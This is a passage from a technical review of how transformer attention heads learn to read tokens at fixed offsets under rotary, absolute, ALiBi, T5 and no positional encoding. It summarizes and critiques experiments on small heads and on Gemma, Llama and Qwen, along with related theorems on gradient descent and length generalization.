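For $K=1$, the average query is closer to the unturned key than to the turned one, and the averaged score peaks at distance 0. Based on position alone, this head would attend to the current token. It attends to the previous token instead because, when the query and key come from the same token, the parts specific to that token no longer average out. Singh and colleagues explain that these parts lower the current token's score, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. The head L2H2 in GPT-2 small excludes the current token in a similar way.

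This solution worked less well on longer sequences. At length 48, accuracy was 0.83 for $K=1$ but 1.00 for $K=2$. The rotary models of Han and colleagues also read the previous token less reliably than the token five back. If those models also relied on suppressing the current token, that would help explain the difference, but Han and colleagues did not examine how the models treated that token.

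### A correct peak with a shrinking weight

The rotary head keeps the right peak on longer sequences, but more tokens compete with the target in the softmax. If every sequence had the averaged scores, the target's weight at length $L$ would be

$$\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar r_L},$$

where $\bar r_L$ is the average weight of the other positions relative to the target's. A position that scores 2 lower than the target, for example, has a relative weight of $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. If $\bar r_L$ stays roughly constant, the weight follows a curve of the form $1/(a + c\,(L-1))$.

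Singh and colleagues fitted this curve to the attention of their trained heads. It accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in $1/\alpha$. The last two columns follow from their fitted values.

| $K$ | $a$ | $c$ | Weight at length 16 | Weight at length 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.0220 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.0067 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0096 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

All three heads look equally good at the longest training length. By length 48, the previous-token head has lost far more attention weight on its target than the others have. If the fit for $K=2$ still held at 1,000 tokens, the target would get about 13% of the attention weight, though nobody has tested these heads at that length.

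The paper also derives a lower bound on the target's attention weight from the score of the strongest competitor alone. In one $K=2$ head, that competitor scored 2.30 below the target, which guarantees a weight of at least 0.18 at length 48. The measured weight was 0.69. The bound is loose because it treats all 47 other positions as if they scored as high as the strongest competitor.

Accuracy falls more slowly than the weight on the target because the remaining weight is spread over many different tokens. If the model outputs the token with the most weight, it is correct whenever the target's share is above one half. The previous-token head still gives the target an average share of 0.54 at length 48, so its errors probably come from sequences whose tokens reduce that share well below the average.

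Wider heads and longer training sequences both slow the loss. With $K=2$, $c$ was 0.0171 at width 32, 0.0070 at width 64 and 0.0004 at width 128. Training on lengths of up to 32 instead of 16 reduced $c$ from 0.0070 to 0.0021. Splitting width 64 across four heads, which leaves each with 8 pairs instead of 32, lowered the peak weight at length 48 from 0.69 to 0.30. Singh and colleagues attribute the effect of width to the number of pairs, since more pairs allow a sharper peak. Each setting was run only once, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

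### Position vectors that training never reaches

The absolute head fails for a different reason. In a sequence of 20 tokens, the last position and its target both lie beyond the training range, where the position vectors are untrained. In experiments with $K=2$, Singh and colleagues found that without weight decay these vectors kept their random starting values, with a norm of 8.08, close to the trained vectors' 8.18. With weight decay, their norm shrank to 0.20. Accuracy on longer sequences was between 0.08 and 0.10 in both cases, so the failure does not depend on the norm of the untrained vectors.

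The head still attended most to one position, but that position was within the training range. Without weight decay, it was near the middle of the range and varied between runs. With the strongest weight decay, it was close to position 14, the correct target in the longest training sequences. Attention stayed near position 14 even when the sequence had 48 tokens.

Changing the position vectors after training did not help. Interpolating the trained vectors to cover more positions, reusing the last trained vector, and rescaling the position numbers all left accuracy at 0.05 to 0.06. Squeezing 48 positions into the space of 16 makes each step a third as long, so "two back" no longer matches anything the head learned. Earlier work that Singh and colleagues cite did restore length generalization by training with randomly chosen, larger position numbers. That fits their explanation, since the later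 vectors then receive a gradient.

Han and colleagues worked out how often such a head would find the target by luck. They treat the unseen vectors as random draws independent of the trained matrix. If the highest score falls on one of the untrained positions before the current one, each of those positions is equally likely to have it, so the chance of hitting the target is at most one divided by their number. The theorem assumes that the target is one of these positions and that no two positions tie for the highest score.

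In a simulated sequence of 30 tokens with a training length of 20, the last row has nine untrained positions besides the current one. When the highest score fell on one of these nine, it fell on the target 11.5% of the time, against a predicted 11.1%. Over all cases, the target had the highest score only 3.4% of the time, because the highest score usually fell on a trained position or on the current one. At length 60, the target had the highest score 1.6% of the time.

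Even so, in 20% to 35% of the random draws, some matrix would have read the right position in every new row, but training provides no information for choosing it. The absolute models that Han and colleagues trained were 8% accurate on the previous token, which is the guessing rate for 12 tokens. These models reused the last trained vector for all later positions, so the new positions' attention scores tied exactly instead of differing at random.

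A larger model with learned absolute positions also failed beyond the training length. Singh and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, four heads per layer, MLPs and layer normalization to output the token three back at every position, again on sequences of at most 16 tokens. At length 48, the rotary version had an accuracy of 1.00 and the absolute version 0.37. The 0.37 is an average over all positions, including the first 16, so it is not directly comparable to the single head's 0.07.

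| Length | Accuracy with learned absolute encoding | Fraction of positions seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The absolute model evidently handled the trained positions well and got almost all later ones wrong. The rotary solution also persisted with the added layers and heads. In the copying head, the shared direction accounted for 98% of the keys' mean squared length in the rotary model, compared with 4% in the absolute model.

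### Linear attention fits the task but does not extrapolate

To test whether the softmax matters, Singh and colleagues replaced it with the raw score divided by the sequence length. With rotary encoding, $K=2$ and width 64, this linear head was 96% accurate at length 16 but 7% accurate at length 48, while the softmax head was 100% accurate at both. The similarity between the query and the turned key was 0.11 in the linear head and 0.83 in the softmax head, and the linear head's keys had almost no shared direction. Doubling the width made little difference.

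A rotary head with 32 pairs has 64 numbers that shape its curve over distance, one strength and one angle per pair. Training sequences of up to 16 tokens contain only 16 distances, from 0 to 15. Many curves fit those distances but take arbitrary values at longer ones. The linear model of Sabbaghi and colleagues avoided this problem because each distance had its own weight, which could go to zero if unused, whereas a rotary head uses the same waves for all distances.

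The paper's claim that the softmax removes this freedom is not quite right, because a softmax head builds its scores from the same waves and sees the same 16 distances. The softmax instead changes how much a badly behaved score affects the output. Linear attention adds in every unseen distance in proportion to its score, positive or negative. Under a softmax, a distance that scores 2.3 below the target gets only a tenth of the target's weight. The softmax also favors a target score well above the rest, which may make the pairs peak together. This could explain why the trained curves stayed low out to length 48, but no theorem guarantees it for distances the head has never seen.

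### Relative biases: T5 and ALiBi

A T5-style bias, which Singh and colleagues also tried, shares rotary encoding's advantage over learned absolute positions. It learned to read any offset they tested, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on longer sequences. They attribute the drop to the bias using a single number for all distant tokens, so that each extra token takes an equal share of weight away from the target.

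The ranking is different for ordinary text. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained language models on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia and tested them on longer ones. Predictions kept improving with up to 600 extra tokens with the T5 bias, compared with 200 for rotary encoding and about 20 for sinusoidal encoding. Predicting text uses many attention patterns besides fixed offsets, so an encoding that copies well from a fixed distance may not extend best overall.

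Press and colleagues introduced ALiBi in the same paper. ALiBi's slope is the penalty for each step back. In the copying task of Singh and colleagues, an ALiBi head had an accuracy of about 0.97 for $K=1$ at all lengths. For $K=2$ its accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.13, and it still attended to the previous token, because the penalty always favours the nearer of two tokens.

The first result is harder to reconcile with a proof by Han and colleagues. Because ALiBi's positional score changes by the same amount with every step, it must be highest on the current token or the first one, never on the previous token alone. Consistent with this, ALiBi models with one layer and one head were only 18% accurate at reading the previous token at length 60 in their experiments. Accuracy was below 80% even at the training lengths, so longer sequences were not the cause.

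The proof covers only the positional part of the score, so the head trained by Singh and colleagues could still attend to the previous token by using content to suppress the current one, as their rotary head does for $K=1$. The penalty would then give the previous token the highest score. The paper does not check this for ALiBi, but it fits the other results. As in GPT-2 small, this method works only for $K=1$ and can fail when the previous token matches the current one. That happens in one sequence out of 20, so accuracy should be slightly below 1. The weights also shrink by a constant factor with each step back, so distant tokens take almost no weight from the target, which would explain why accuracy did not fall with length.

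The one-head models of Han and colleagues could in principle have learned the same trick, but the slope may have prevented it. Under the formula of Press and colleagues, a layer with $n$ heads uses slopes that start at $2^{-8/n}$ and shrink by that same factor from one head to the next. Eight heads have slopes from 1/2 down to 1/256. A single head has a slope of 1/256, or 0.004, which is almost flat. In a sequence of 20 tokens with the current token excluded, the previous token would get 5.5% of the weight, against 5.3% under uniform attention. Training cannot make up for this, because the slope is fixed and the content scores do not depend on distance. With a slope of 1/2, the previous token would get 39% and the one before it 24%.

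With four heads, the slopes start at 1/4, and the models of Han and colleagues with two layers and four heads per layer did reach an accuracy of 1.00, though the extra layer may also have helped. Han and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, against 4,000 steps at 0.001 in the other study, so their single head may have had too little training to learn the suppression. More training would not be enough for a head with a slope of 1/256, however. Han and colleagues say only that their slopes were fixed and geometric, and Singh and colleagues do not state theirs, so the slope remains a conjectural explanation. Retraining the one-head model with a slope of 1/2 would test it.

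## How gradient descent forms fixed-offset heads under rotary encoding

In the rotary heads that Singh and colleagues trained, the average query ended up pointing in roughly the same direction as the average key rotated back by the offset. They did not prove that gradient descent must produce this alignment. Cheng and colleagues give a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer. The proof's assumptions come from measurements on Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three open language models with rotary encoding.

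### Fixed-offset heads in three language models

Cheng and colleagues ran each model on 500 prompts from a benchmark of long documents, cut to 6,000 tokens each. For every head and offset, they took the attention weight on the token that far back and averaged it over all rows and prompts. They left out the first four positions, which attract unusually high weights. A head counted as a fixed-offset head if this average reached 0.1 for some offset from 0 to 4. Uniform attention would give an average of about 0.0015.

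The threshold also admits heads that put most of their weight elsewhere. These are the highest averages at each offset:

| Offset | Gemma-7B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Some heads put most of their weight on one position, but only at offsets 0 and 1. Gemma and Llama each have one head with the highest value at all of offsets 2, 3 and 4. These two heads seem to spread their attention over the last few tokens.

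Eight of nine previous-token heads, the three strongest from each model, put more weight on the previous token in random tokens than in real text. One Qwen head's weight rose from 0.66 in real text to 0.90 on random tokens. This is probably because any content matching that remains in these heads has more effect in real text. The pattern was less robust at longer offsets, where one Qwen head's weight on the token four back fell from 0.11 in real text to 0.05 on random tokens.

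The test by Cheng and colleagues shows only that trained heads can produce the pattern without meaningful text. This is too weak to support their conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture. Training still had to produce the weights, and GPT-2 small has previous-token heads even though it does not use rotary encoding.

For a head to ignore content, its queries and keys must barely vary between tokens. To check this, Cheng and colleagues took the queries of a whole prompt before rotation and calculated how much of their total squared length lies along a single direction. They did the same for the keys. In Gemma's strongest previous-token head, one direction accounts for 89% of this total for the queries and 94% for the keys, compared with 34% for the vectors that enter the head. In each model, the average over the selected heads exceeds 90% for either the queries or the keys.

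Often only the queries or only the keys are that uniform. In Qwen's strongest previous-token head, the figure is 96% for the queries but 71% for the keys, so the score still depends somewhat on the token being read. The keys were about as uniform as this in the small heads that Singh and colleagues studied, and those heads also worked.

### The fast pairs carry the offset

To see which rotary pairs matter, Cheng and colleagues divided them into a fast, a medium and a slow band. In Llama and Qwen, which have 64 pairs per head, each band has 21 or 22. The researchers then left six evenly spaced pairs in one band unrotated, so that these pairs no longer depended on distance. The table shows the average attention weight on the previous token, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

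| Head | All pairs rotated | Six fast pairs unrotated | Six medium pairs unrotated | Six slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0, head 7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama, layer 0, head 2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama, layer 14, head 26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen, layer 21, head 15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen, layer 13, head 13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
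| Gemma, layer 19, head 13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

The fast pairs clearly matter most in the first five heads, but a large drop in attention weight can come from a much smaller proportional drop in attention score. If the previous token competes with 3,000 tokens that all have equal scores, a fall in its weight from 0.56 to 0.11 means that its lead in attention score shrank from about 8.2 to 6.0. This 28% loss is roughly in line with altering six of 21 pairs, so the large drops do not mean that the six altered pairs produced nearly all of that lead.

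The last row does not fit because the weight fell by the same amount whichever band Cheng and colleagues altered. The same happened in another of Gemma's three strongest previous-token heads. No particular band can explain such a drop, and the researchers do not offer another explanation.

Medium pairs turn too slowly to distinguish neighbouring tokens. In Llama, the fastest of them turns by about 0.0135 radians per token, so its score is only 0.009% below its maximum one step away from the target. At 100 steps the score is 78% below its maximum, so medium pairs can still suppress distant tokens.

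Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, had already linked fast pairs to such heads in Gemma-7B. They measured the length of each pair's part of the query and key, because the product of the two lengths limits how much the pair can add to the score. The slow pairs were the longest in most of the model, but two heads in the first layer had unusually long fast pairs. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous one. These are almost certainly the first-layer heads in which Cheng and colleagues measured average weights of 1.00 and 0.90.

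Barbero and colleagues also proved that a rotary head can put as much weight as desired on the previous token if its query and key are constant, align perfectly after a one-step rotation, and have large enough norms for the maximum sequence length. Gemma's previous-token head resembles this construction only loosely. For seven tokens in one prompt, the previous token's score was 18% to 45% of the maximum possible for vectors with those norms. For the head that attends to the current token, the corresponding range was 70% to 81% over six tokens. In the previous-token head, the previous token still scored 11 to 30 higher than the current token, so the current token received almost no weight.

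Fast pairs can also help a head whose attention depends on content. Another Gemma head attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to a marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues attribute the one-step distance to the head's fast pairs. A slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, makes the head favor the start marker at any distance within Gemma's 8,000-token context.

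But a model trained without the fastest pairs can do nearly as well. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with a quarter of the pairs unrotated, and measured their prediction error as perplexity.

| Pairs left unrotated | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |

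Without the fastest quarter, no pair turns by more than 0.1 radians per token, so the best remaining pair's cosine drops by only 0.005 one token away from the target, instead of 0.46. The model may compensate with longer queries and keys, or find the previous token in another way. Barbero and colleagues do not report whether these models have previous-token heads. Their results and the interventions by Cheng and colleagues suggest that trained models rely on fast pairs when they have them but can learn to work without them.

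### Why queries and keys barely vary

The incoming vectors vary widely between tokens, and neither the query matrix nor the key matrix is close to rank one. The uniformity of the queries and keys must therefore come from how the matrices act on the vectors. Cheng and colleagues traced this in the first layer, where a token's vector does not yet depend on its context.

In Gemma and Llama, the vectors of all tokens share a component. For each head, Cheng and colleagues found the direction the query matrix responds to most strongly overall, and measured each token's component along it. In Gemma's three first-layer heads, this component varied across tokens by only 4% to 8% of its average. In the two Llama heads with short offsets, it varied by 20% to 34%. Along random directions, the variation was around ten times the average.

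The token vectors all make about the same angle with a common axis, so they lie near a cone. The query and key matrices amplify the part of each vector along this axis and keep relatively little of the rest. The low variation also rules out a case that the earlier measurement would miss, in which half the keys point in exactly the opposite direction to the others. Those keys would still lie along the same line as the others, but their scores would have the wrong sign.

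Qwen uses a simpler method. It adds a trainable constant, the bias, to every query and key. In the first-layer heads that Cheng and colleagues list, the key bias has a length of 109 to 467, while the token-dependent part of the key has an average length of 7 to 10, so the keys are almost identical across tokens. The query bias is usually only 1.3 to 3 times as long as the token-dependent part of the query.

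A bias is also easy to train for this purpose, since every token contributes to its gradient. The measurements do not show how training produced the large biases or the cone. They also cover only the first layer, although many of the previous-token heads are in much deeper layers.

### A head that can learn only a curve over distance

The proof uses a regression task. Each prompt lists pairs $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$ and ends with a question $x_q$. Every $x$ is one of $K$ perpendicular unit vectors, chosen at random, and $y = w^\top x$. The vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, and the model must predict $w^\top x_q$. It can do so by finding an earlier copy of $x_q$ and repeating the $y$ that followed. (In this task $K$ is the number of possible inputs, not the offset.)

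This requires an induction head that operates on numbers instead of words, so the first layer must let each $y$ token attend to the $x$ just before it.

As in the proof of Nichani and colleagues, each layer appends its output to its input. Every token's vector has a constant part $c$, identical for all tokens, and a separate part for its content. This is an idealized cone. Cheng and colleagues fix most of the weights:

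| Part of the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| First-layer queries | Trained from zero, using only $c$ |
| First-layer keys | Frozen: the same vector for every token, with length 1 in each rotary pair |
| Second-layer queries | Trained from the identity matrix, using only content |
| Second-layer keys, all values, output | Frozen at settings that pass on the right information |

Training has two stages, the first for the first-layer queries and the second for the second-layer queries. Both stages use the exact average of the squared error.

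Because $c$ never changes, the first layer has one query $q$ and one key $\kappa$ for all tokens. The score at distance $k$ is $\phi(k) = q^\top R_{-k}\kappa$. Let $P_k$ be the total push that the loss gives to all scores at distance $k$. With learning rate $\eta$, one gradient step changes the query by

$$\Delta q = \eta \sum_{k'} P_{k'}\, R_{-k'}\kappa .$$

Each distance thus adds to the query a copy of the key, turned back by that many steps and scaled by that distance's push. If distance 1 has by far the largest push, the query will point along the key turned back by one step. Singh and colleagues found this same alignment, and here it follows from the gradient.

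Turned copies of the same key overlap, however, so a push on one distance also changes the scores at others:

$$\Delta\phi(k) = \eta \sum_{k'} P_{k'}\, D(k-k'), \qquad D(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{d_c/2} \cos(\theta_s x),$$

where $d_c/2$ is the number of rotary pairs that act on $c$. The central assumption of the proof is that $D$ is nearly a spike, with one value at $x = 0$ and almost the same lower value everywhere else:

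$$\big|D(x) - C_1\,\mathbb{1}[x=0] - C_2\big| \le \frac{L\,C_1}{N} \quad\text{for all } |x| \le N .$$

Here $N$ is the prompt length, and $C_1$, $C_2$ and $L$ are constants. The background level $C_2$ has no effect because the pushes in each row sum to zero, which leaves $\Delta\phi(k) \approx \eta\,C_1 P_k$. Under this assumption, each distance's score responds only to its own push, as it would in a head with a relative bias, which has one trainable number per distance.

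### The theorem and its rates

The learned offset is 1 because the task places every $y$ one step after its $x$. The frequency condition does not favour short distances. Cheng and colleagues argue that if the data placed each $y$ $\Delta$ steps after its $x$, the same reasoning would produce an offset of $\Delta$. Attending one step back helps only the $y$ tokens, but the $x$ tokens learn to do it too because all rows share one curve over distance.

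The first stage takes at most a number of steps of order

$$\frac{K N \log N}{\eta_1 C_1} + \frac{K \log\!\big(1/(K\varepsilon_1)\big)}{\varepsilon_1\, \eta_1 C_1},$$

where $\eta_1$ is the learning rate. At the end of it, the previous token has a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon_1$ in every row, with $\varepsilon_1$ of order $N^{-1/2}$.

The first term covers the slow start, when attention is nearly uniform. Each step then adds at least order $\eta_1 C_1/(KN)$ to the lead of distance 1, which must reach about $\log N$ before the previous token outweighs the other tokens. After that, the previous token has substantial weight in every row, and its lead grows by at least order $\eta_1 C_1/K^2$ per step, which no longer depends on the prompt length. The second term accounts for growth slowing again as the weight approaches 1.

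Doubling the prompt length slightly more than doubles the first term, but it increases the bound for the table of position pairs more than elevenfold. The tasks and starting values differ, so the two bounds can't be used to compare speed fairly. The rotary bound shrinks as the learning rate grows, and Cheng and colleagues argue that one sufficiently large step could almost complete the stage. Such a step is safe here because the first gradient already favours the right distance.

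The second stage takes at most order

$$\frac{K^2\log K}{\eta_2} + \frac{K\log\!\big(K\varepsilon_2^{-1/2}\big)}{\eta_2\,\varepsilon_2}$$

steps, where $\eta_2$ is its learning rate. By then the last token attends almost entirely to positions that match the question. The final loss is at most $\varepsilon_2$, which is of order $N^{-1/4}$ at most, so halving that bound takes prompts 16 times longer. The theorem also requires $N$ to be much larger than both the vector width $d$ and a polynomial in $K$.

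Cheng and colleagues say that the trained model generalizes to unfamiliar inputs. In the theorem, these are new values of $w$, including values outside the training distribution. The attention pattern does not depend on $w$, so the model still copies the right $y$. The theorem does not cover longer prompts or new input vectors, and it does not prove the result of the random-token experiment.

### No set of frequencies meets the spike condition

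The frequency condition conflicts with the requirement of long prompts. Put the values $D(i-j) - C_2$ for all pairs of positions into an $N \times N$ matrix. Each cosine has rank 2 and the constant adds at most 1, so the rank is at most $d_c+1$. For any symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared entries is at least the square of the diagonal sum divided by the rank. Here the diagonal sum is about $N C_1$, and therefore

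$$\sum_{i,j}\big(D(i-j)-C_2\big)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N^2 C_1^2}{d_c+1}.$$

The diagonal contributes only about $N C_1^2$ to this total. When $N$ is much larger than $d_c$, nearly all of it must come from the other entries, so their typical size is at least about $C_1/\sqrt{d_c+1}$. This holds for any choice of frequencies, and the error does not shrink as prompts get longer. The condition, however, allows an error of only $L C_1/N$, so no frequencies can satisfy it when $L$ is constant and $N$ is much larger than $d$.

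With 64 pairs, for example, the typical error is at least 9% of the spike's height. At 6,000 tokens and with $L = 1$, the condition allows an error of at most 0.02%. So the theorem, as stated, does not apply to any rotary encoding at the lengths it is meant to cover.

The mechanism may still work under a weaker condition. If training directly raises only the score for distance 1 and the error is 9%, the score for a typical other distance moves by about 9% as much, up or down. The previous token still gets the highest score, and further training can widen the gap. A proof would have to show that these errors do not build up over many training steps and thousands of distances.

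The usual rotary speeds also make $D$ less like a spike than this bound requires. In a head with 32 equally weighted pairs and the usual constant of 10,000, $D(0)$ is 32 and $D(1)$ is about 30.9. An update that raises the attention score at distance 1 would therefore raise the scores at distances 0 and 2 by 97% as much. Most of this overlap comes from the pairs that rotate slowly.

As evidence for the condition, Cheng and colleagues add up the cosines of only the "active" frequencies in trained heads, those that contribute at least a tenth as much as the strongest. The resulting curves peak sharply at zero. But training has already selected those frequencies, whereas the proof requires a sharp peak from the first training step.

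Because of the frozen weights, first-layer queries and keys cannot use content, the key has equal length in every pair, and the second layer starts out attending to matches. Training therefore only has to find which distance is useful. In a real model, it must also suppress the differences between tokens. Singh and colleagues saw this suppression within 200 steps in their small head, but the theorem assumes it.

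The assumption about the second layer is more realistic. The proof assumes that content there uses only rotary pairs that turn by at most about $1/N$ radians over the whole prompt. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, calculated from the weights how much each head's scores can change with distance. In four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads were always among the 7% to 30% of heads whose scores could change least. Real induction heads therefore depend relatively little on distance, as the proof assumes.

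### Large offsets may be repeats of small ones

Cheng and colleagues also searched for offsets between 500 and 5,000. They lowered the threshold to 0.001, five times the uniform weight in a row of 5,000 tokens, and found heads that met it in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. The highest average weight they list is 0.0075, at offset 2,294 in a Qwen head, so these heads put nearly all their weight on other tokens.

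Like the short-offset heads, the large-offset heads kept their attention pattern on random tokens and had nearly constant queries or keys. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the same mechanism works at long range. However, many of these heads have dozens of large offsets, and the same offsets recur in different layers. For example, offset 2,294 appears in layers 1, 6 and 24 of Qwen, in heads that also attend to the previous token.

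The rotary speeds may explain this. Offset 2,294 is 2,293 steps beyond the previous token, and with Qwen's rotary constant of 1,000,000, each of the seven fastest pairs returns to within 0.67 radians of its starting angle after that many steps. A head whose fast pairs peak together at distance 1 will therefore have a second, partial peak at distance 2,294, even if training never rewarded attention at that distance.

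The frequency tests are also consistent with fast pairs creating the repeats and medium pairs suppressing them. Leaving six fast pairs unrotated weakened the distant peak in all 24 heads that Cheng and colleagues list for large offsets, while leaving six medium pairs unrotated strengthened it in 15 of them. In one Qwen head, the weight at offset 1,685 rose from 0.0036 to 0.0103.

*WavePrune* tests directly whether models need the repeats. Its method counts each rotary pair only up to the distance where it completes its first full turn, so the fastest pair affects only the nearest six tokens. In a previous-token head of Qwen3-8B, this removed the extra lines of attention at larger distances. It also raised the model's score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks, from 35.7 to 40.0 without further training. Scores improved in four of the five models tested. Models pretrained with the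 method also predicted text beyond their training length better than models pretrained without it.

The paper also proves that in ordinary rotary encoding with constant queries and keys, infinitely many distances score within any given margin of the best one, whatever the frequencies. This is compatible with the guarantee of Barbero and colleagues, because they fix the maximum text length first and then make the norms of the queries and keys large enough for it. Once training has fixed those norms, no head of this kind can keep most of its weight on one token in arbitrarily long text.

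Pruning may make it harder for heads to distinguish a token at an intermediate offset from its neighbours. After pruning, a head that reads 20 tokens back can use only pairs that take at least 20 tokens to turn. With Qwen3's rotation speeds and equal weights, those pairs provide about 8% of the original score difference between the target and its neighbours. The HELMET scores do not show whether any of the models has such a head.

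## How a model without positional encoding gets position from the causal mask

A transformer without positional encoding gets all its information about order from the causal mask. The model needs one layer to produce that information and another to use it.

### One layer sees only a set of tokens

In a first-layer head without positional encoding, the score for reading position $j$ from position $i$ depends only on the two tokens at those positions. The output is a weighted sum over all positions up to $i$, so swapping two earlier tokens only reorders the terms and leaves the total unchanged. The output at "c" is the same for "a b c" and "b a c", even though the previous token is "b" in one and "a" in the other. Adding more heads to the layer or an MLP after it doesn't help, because their outputs don't depend on the order of the earlier tokens either.

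With random tokens, any earlier token is equally likely to be the previous one, so a one-layer model without positional encoding can do no better than guess the token that has occurred most often. The same limit applies to reading the first token. In experiments by Han and colleagues, one-layer models without positional encoding were 16% accurate at reading the first token from positions 21 to 60. This is close to the accuracy of about 17% that guessing the most common token so far would give with their vocabulary of 12.

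A second layer removes this limit. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains that each first-layer output summarizes a different prefix, the tokens up to and including its own position. If the first layer takes plain averages, its outputs are $a$, $(a+b)/2$ and $(a+b+c)/3$ for "a b c", and $b$, $(a+b)/2$ and $(a+b+c)/3$ for "b a c". The first output differs, so a second-layer head at position 3 receives a different set of inputs for each sequence.

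This result is older than many recent papers suggest. According to Irie, a 2019 paper reported that language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers worked well without positional encoding. In those models, the first attention layer mostly attended to the current token, and the second attended evenly to the whole context.

The argument shows only that order can affect the output. A previous-token head also needs its attention score to be highest one step back in every row.

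### A signal of 1/i

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, constructed weights that recover each token's position. The sequence has to begin with a special start token, which counts as position 1. The first layer then works as follows:

1. One head gives every token the same key, so row $i$ puts a weight of $1/i$ on each position.
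2. The head's value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, so its output at position $i$ is $1/i$.
3. The MLP turns $1/i$ into $i$.

In the second layer, the query at position $i$ contains the pair $(1, -i)$ and the key at position $j$ contains $(j, 1)$. Their dot product is $j - i$, so the score depends on distance, as it would with a relative bias.

This scheme separates positions poorly late in a sequence, where the values of $1/i$ at neighbouring positions differ by only about $1/i^2$. The table shows how well the raw signal separates the previous token from the one before it. The last column gives the factor by which a head would have to multiply the signal to give the previous token an attention score 3 higher, and so about 20 times as much weight.

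| Row $i$ | Difference between the signals at $i-2$ and $i-1$ | Factor needed for a lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 216 |
| 100 | 0.00010 | 29,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 3,000,000 |

Rounding also limits how well the model can tell positions apart. Many language models train in bfloat16, a number format with about eight significant binary digits. If a single component carries the position signal, some neighbouring positions beyond about position 180 round to the same value. Spreading the signal over several components could help.

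The MLP moves this difficulty into the conversion from $1/i$ to $i$, which needs a slope of about a million to turn $1/999$ and $1/1000$ into outputs that are one apart. The MLP also has to learn this conversion from the positions that occur in training. Suppose these run to 20 and the MLP is piecewise linear, with a last segment that is correct at positions 19 and 20. If that segment continues past 20, the decoded position is $39 - 380/i$. Position 40 then decodes as 29.5, and no position decodes as more than 39. A head in row 40 that attends to the decoded position one lower than its own would attend to position 36, which is four steps back.

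### What a peak one step back requires

Even a perfectly decoded position does not directly give a previous-token head. The score $j - i$ is highest at the current token, and reversing its sign would favour the first token. ALiBi has the same problem, and the same proof by Han and colleagues rules out a peak anywhere else. Skipping the MLP and using $1/j$ directly doesn't help, because a constant plus a multiple of $1/j$ also rises or falls along the whole row.

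For a peak in between, the keys need at least one more feature that is not a straight-line function of the first. The square of the position would do. If the key contains $j$ and $j^2$, the query can combine them into

$$\beta\big(2(i-K)\,j - j^2\big) = -\beta\big(j-(i-K)\big)^2 + \beta(i-K)^2 .$$

The last term is the same for the whole row, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The score peaks at the token $K$ steps back, and both neighbours score lower by $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, the target gets about 98.7% of the weight in a row of any length, provided the positions are exact. But in row 1,000 the two terms on the left are in the millions, and 16-bit arithmetic would round away a difference of 5. The MLP could also compute sines and cosines of the position, which would let the second layer use the rotation that works for sinusoidal encoding.

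For $K=1$, the head could instead suppress attention to the current token, as L2H2 in GPT-2 small does. This requires a clear difference between neighbouring positions, but doesn't require a curved feature.

Whether one fixed network can track the previous token at every input length depends on its arithmetic. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) studies transformers without positional encoding whose numerical precision stays fixed as the input grows. With a modified form of softmax attention, a head's memory can change but can never return to an earlier state. Remembering the previous token requires replacing the memory at every step, so these networks cannot do it for arbitrarily long inputs. By contrast, attention restricted to a sliding window of width one can remember a fixed number of recent tokens.

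Ordinary floating-point attention can do so too, if the layers can be connected freely. Nowak and colleagues attribute its extra power to rounding, because a token's contribution can be too small to change the softmax's denominator but still change the weighted sum in the numerator. Gradient descent seems unlikely to find a solution that depends on rounding errors, though the theory does not cover training.

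### Overlapping prefixes make neighbours similar

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different source of positional information, one that needs no start token. The first-layer outputs at positions 19 and 20 average almost the same tokens, so they should point in similar directions, whereas the outputs at positions 1 and 20 have little in common.

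A simple case shows the size of the effect. If the first layer takes plain averages and the value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\cos(m_i, m_j) = \sqrt{j/i}, \qquad j \le i .$$

In row 20 this is 0.97 for the previous position, 0.71 for position 10 and 0.22 for position 1.

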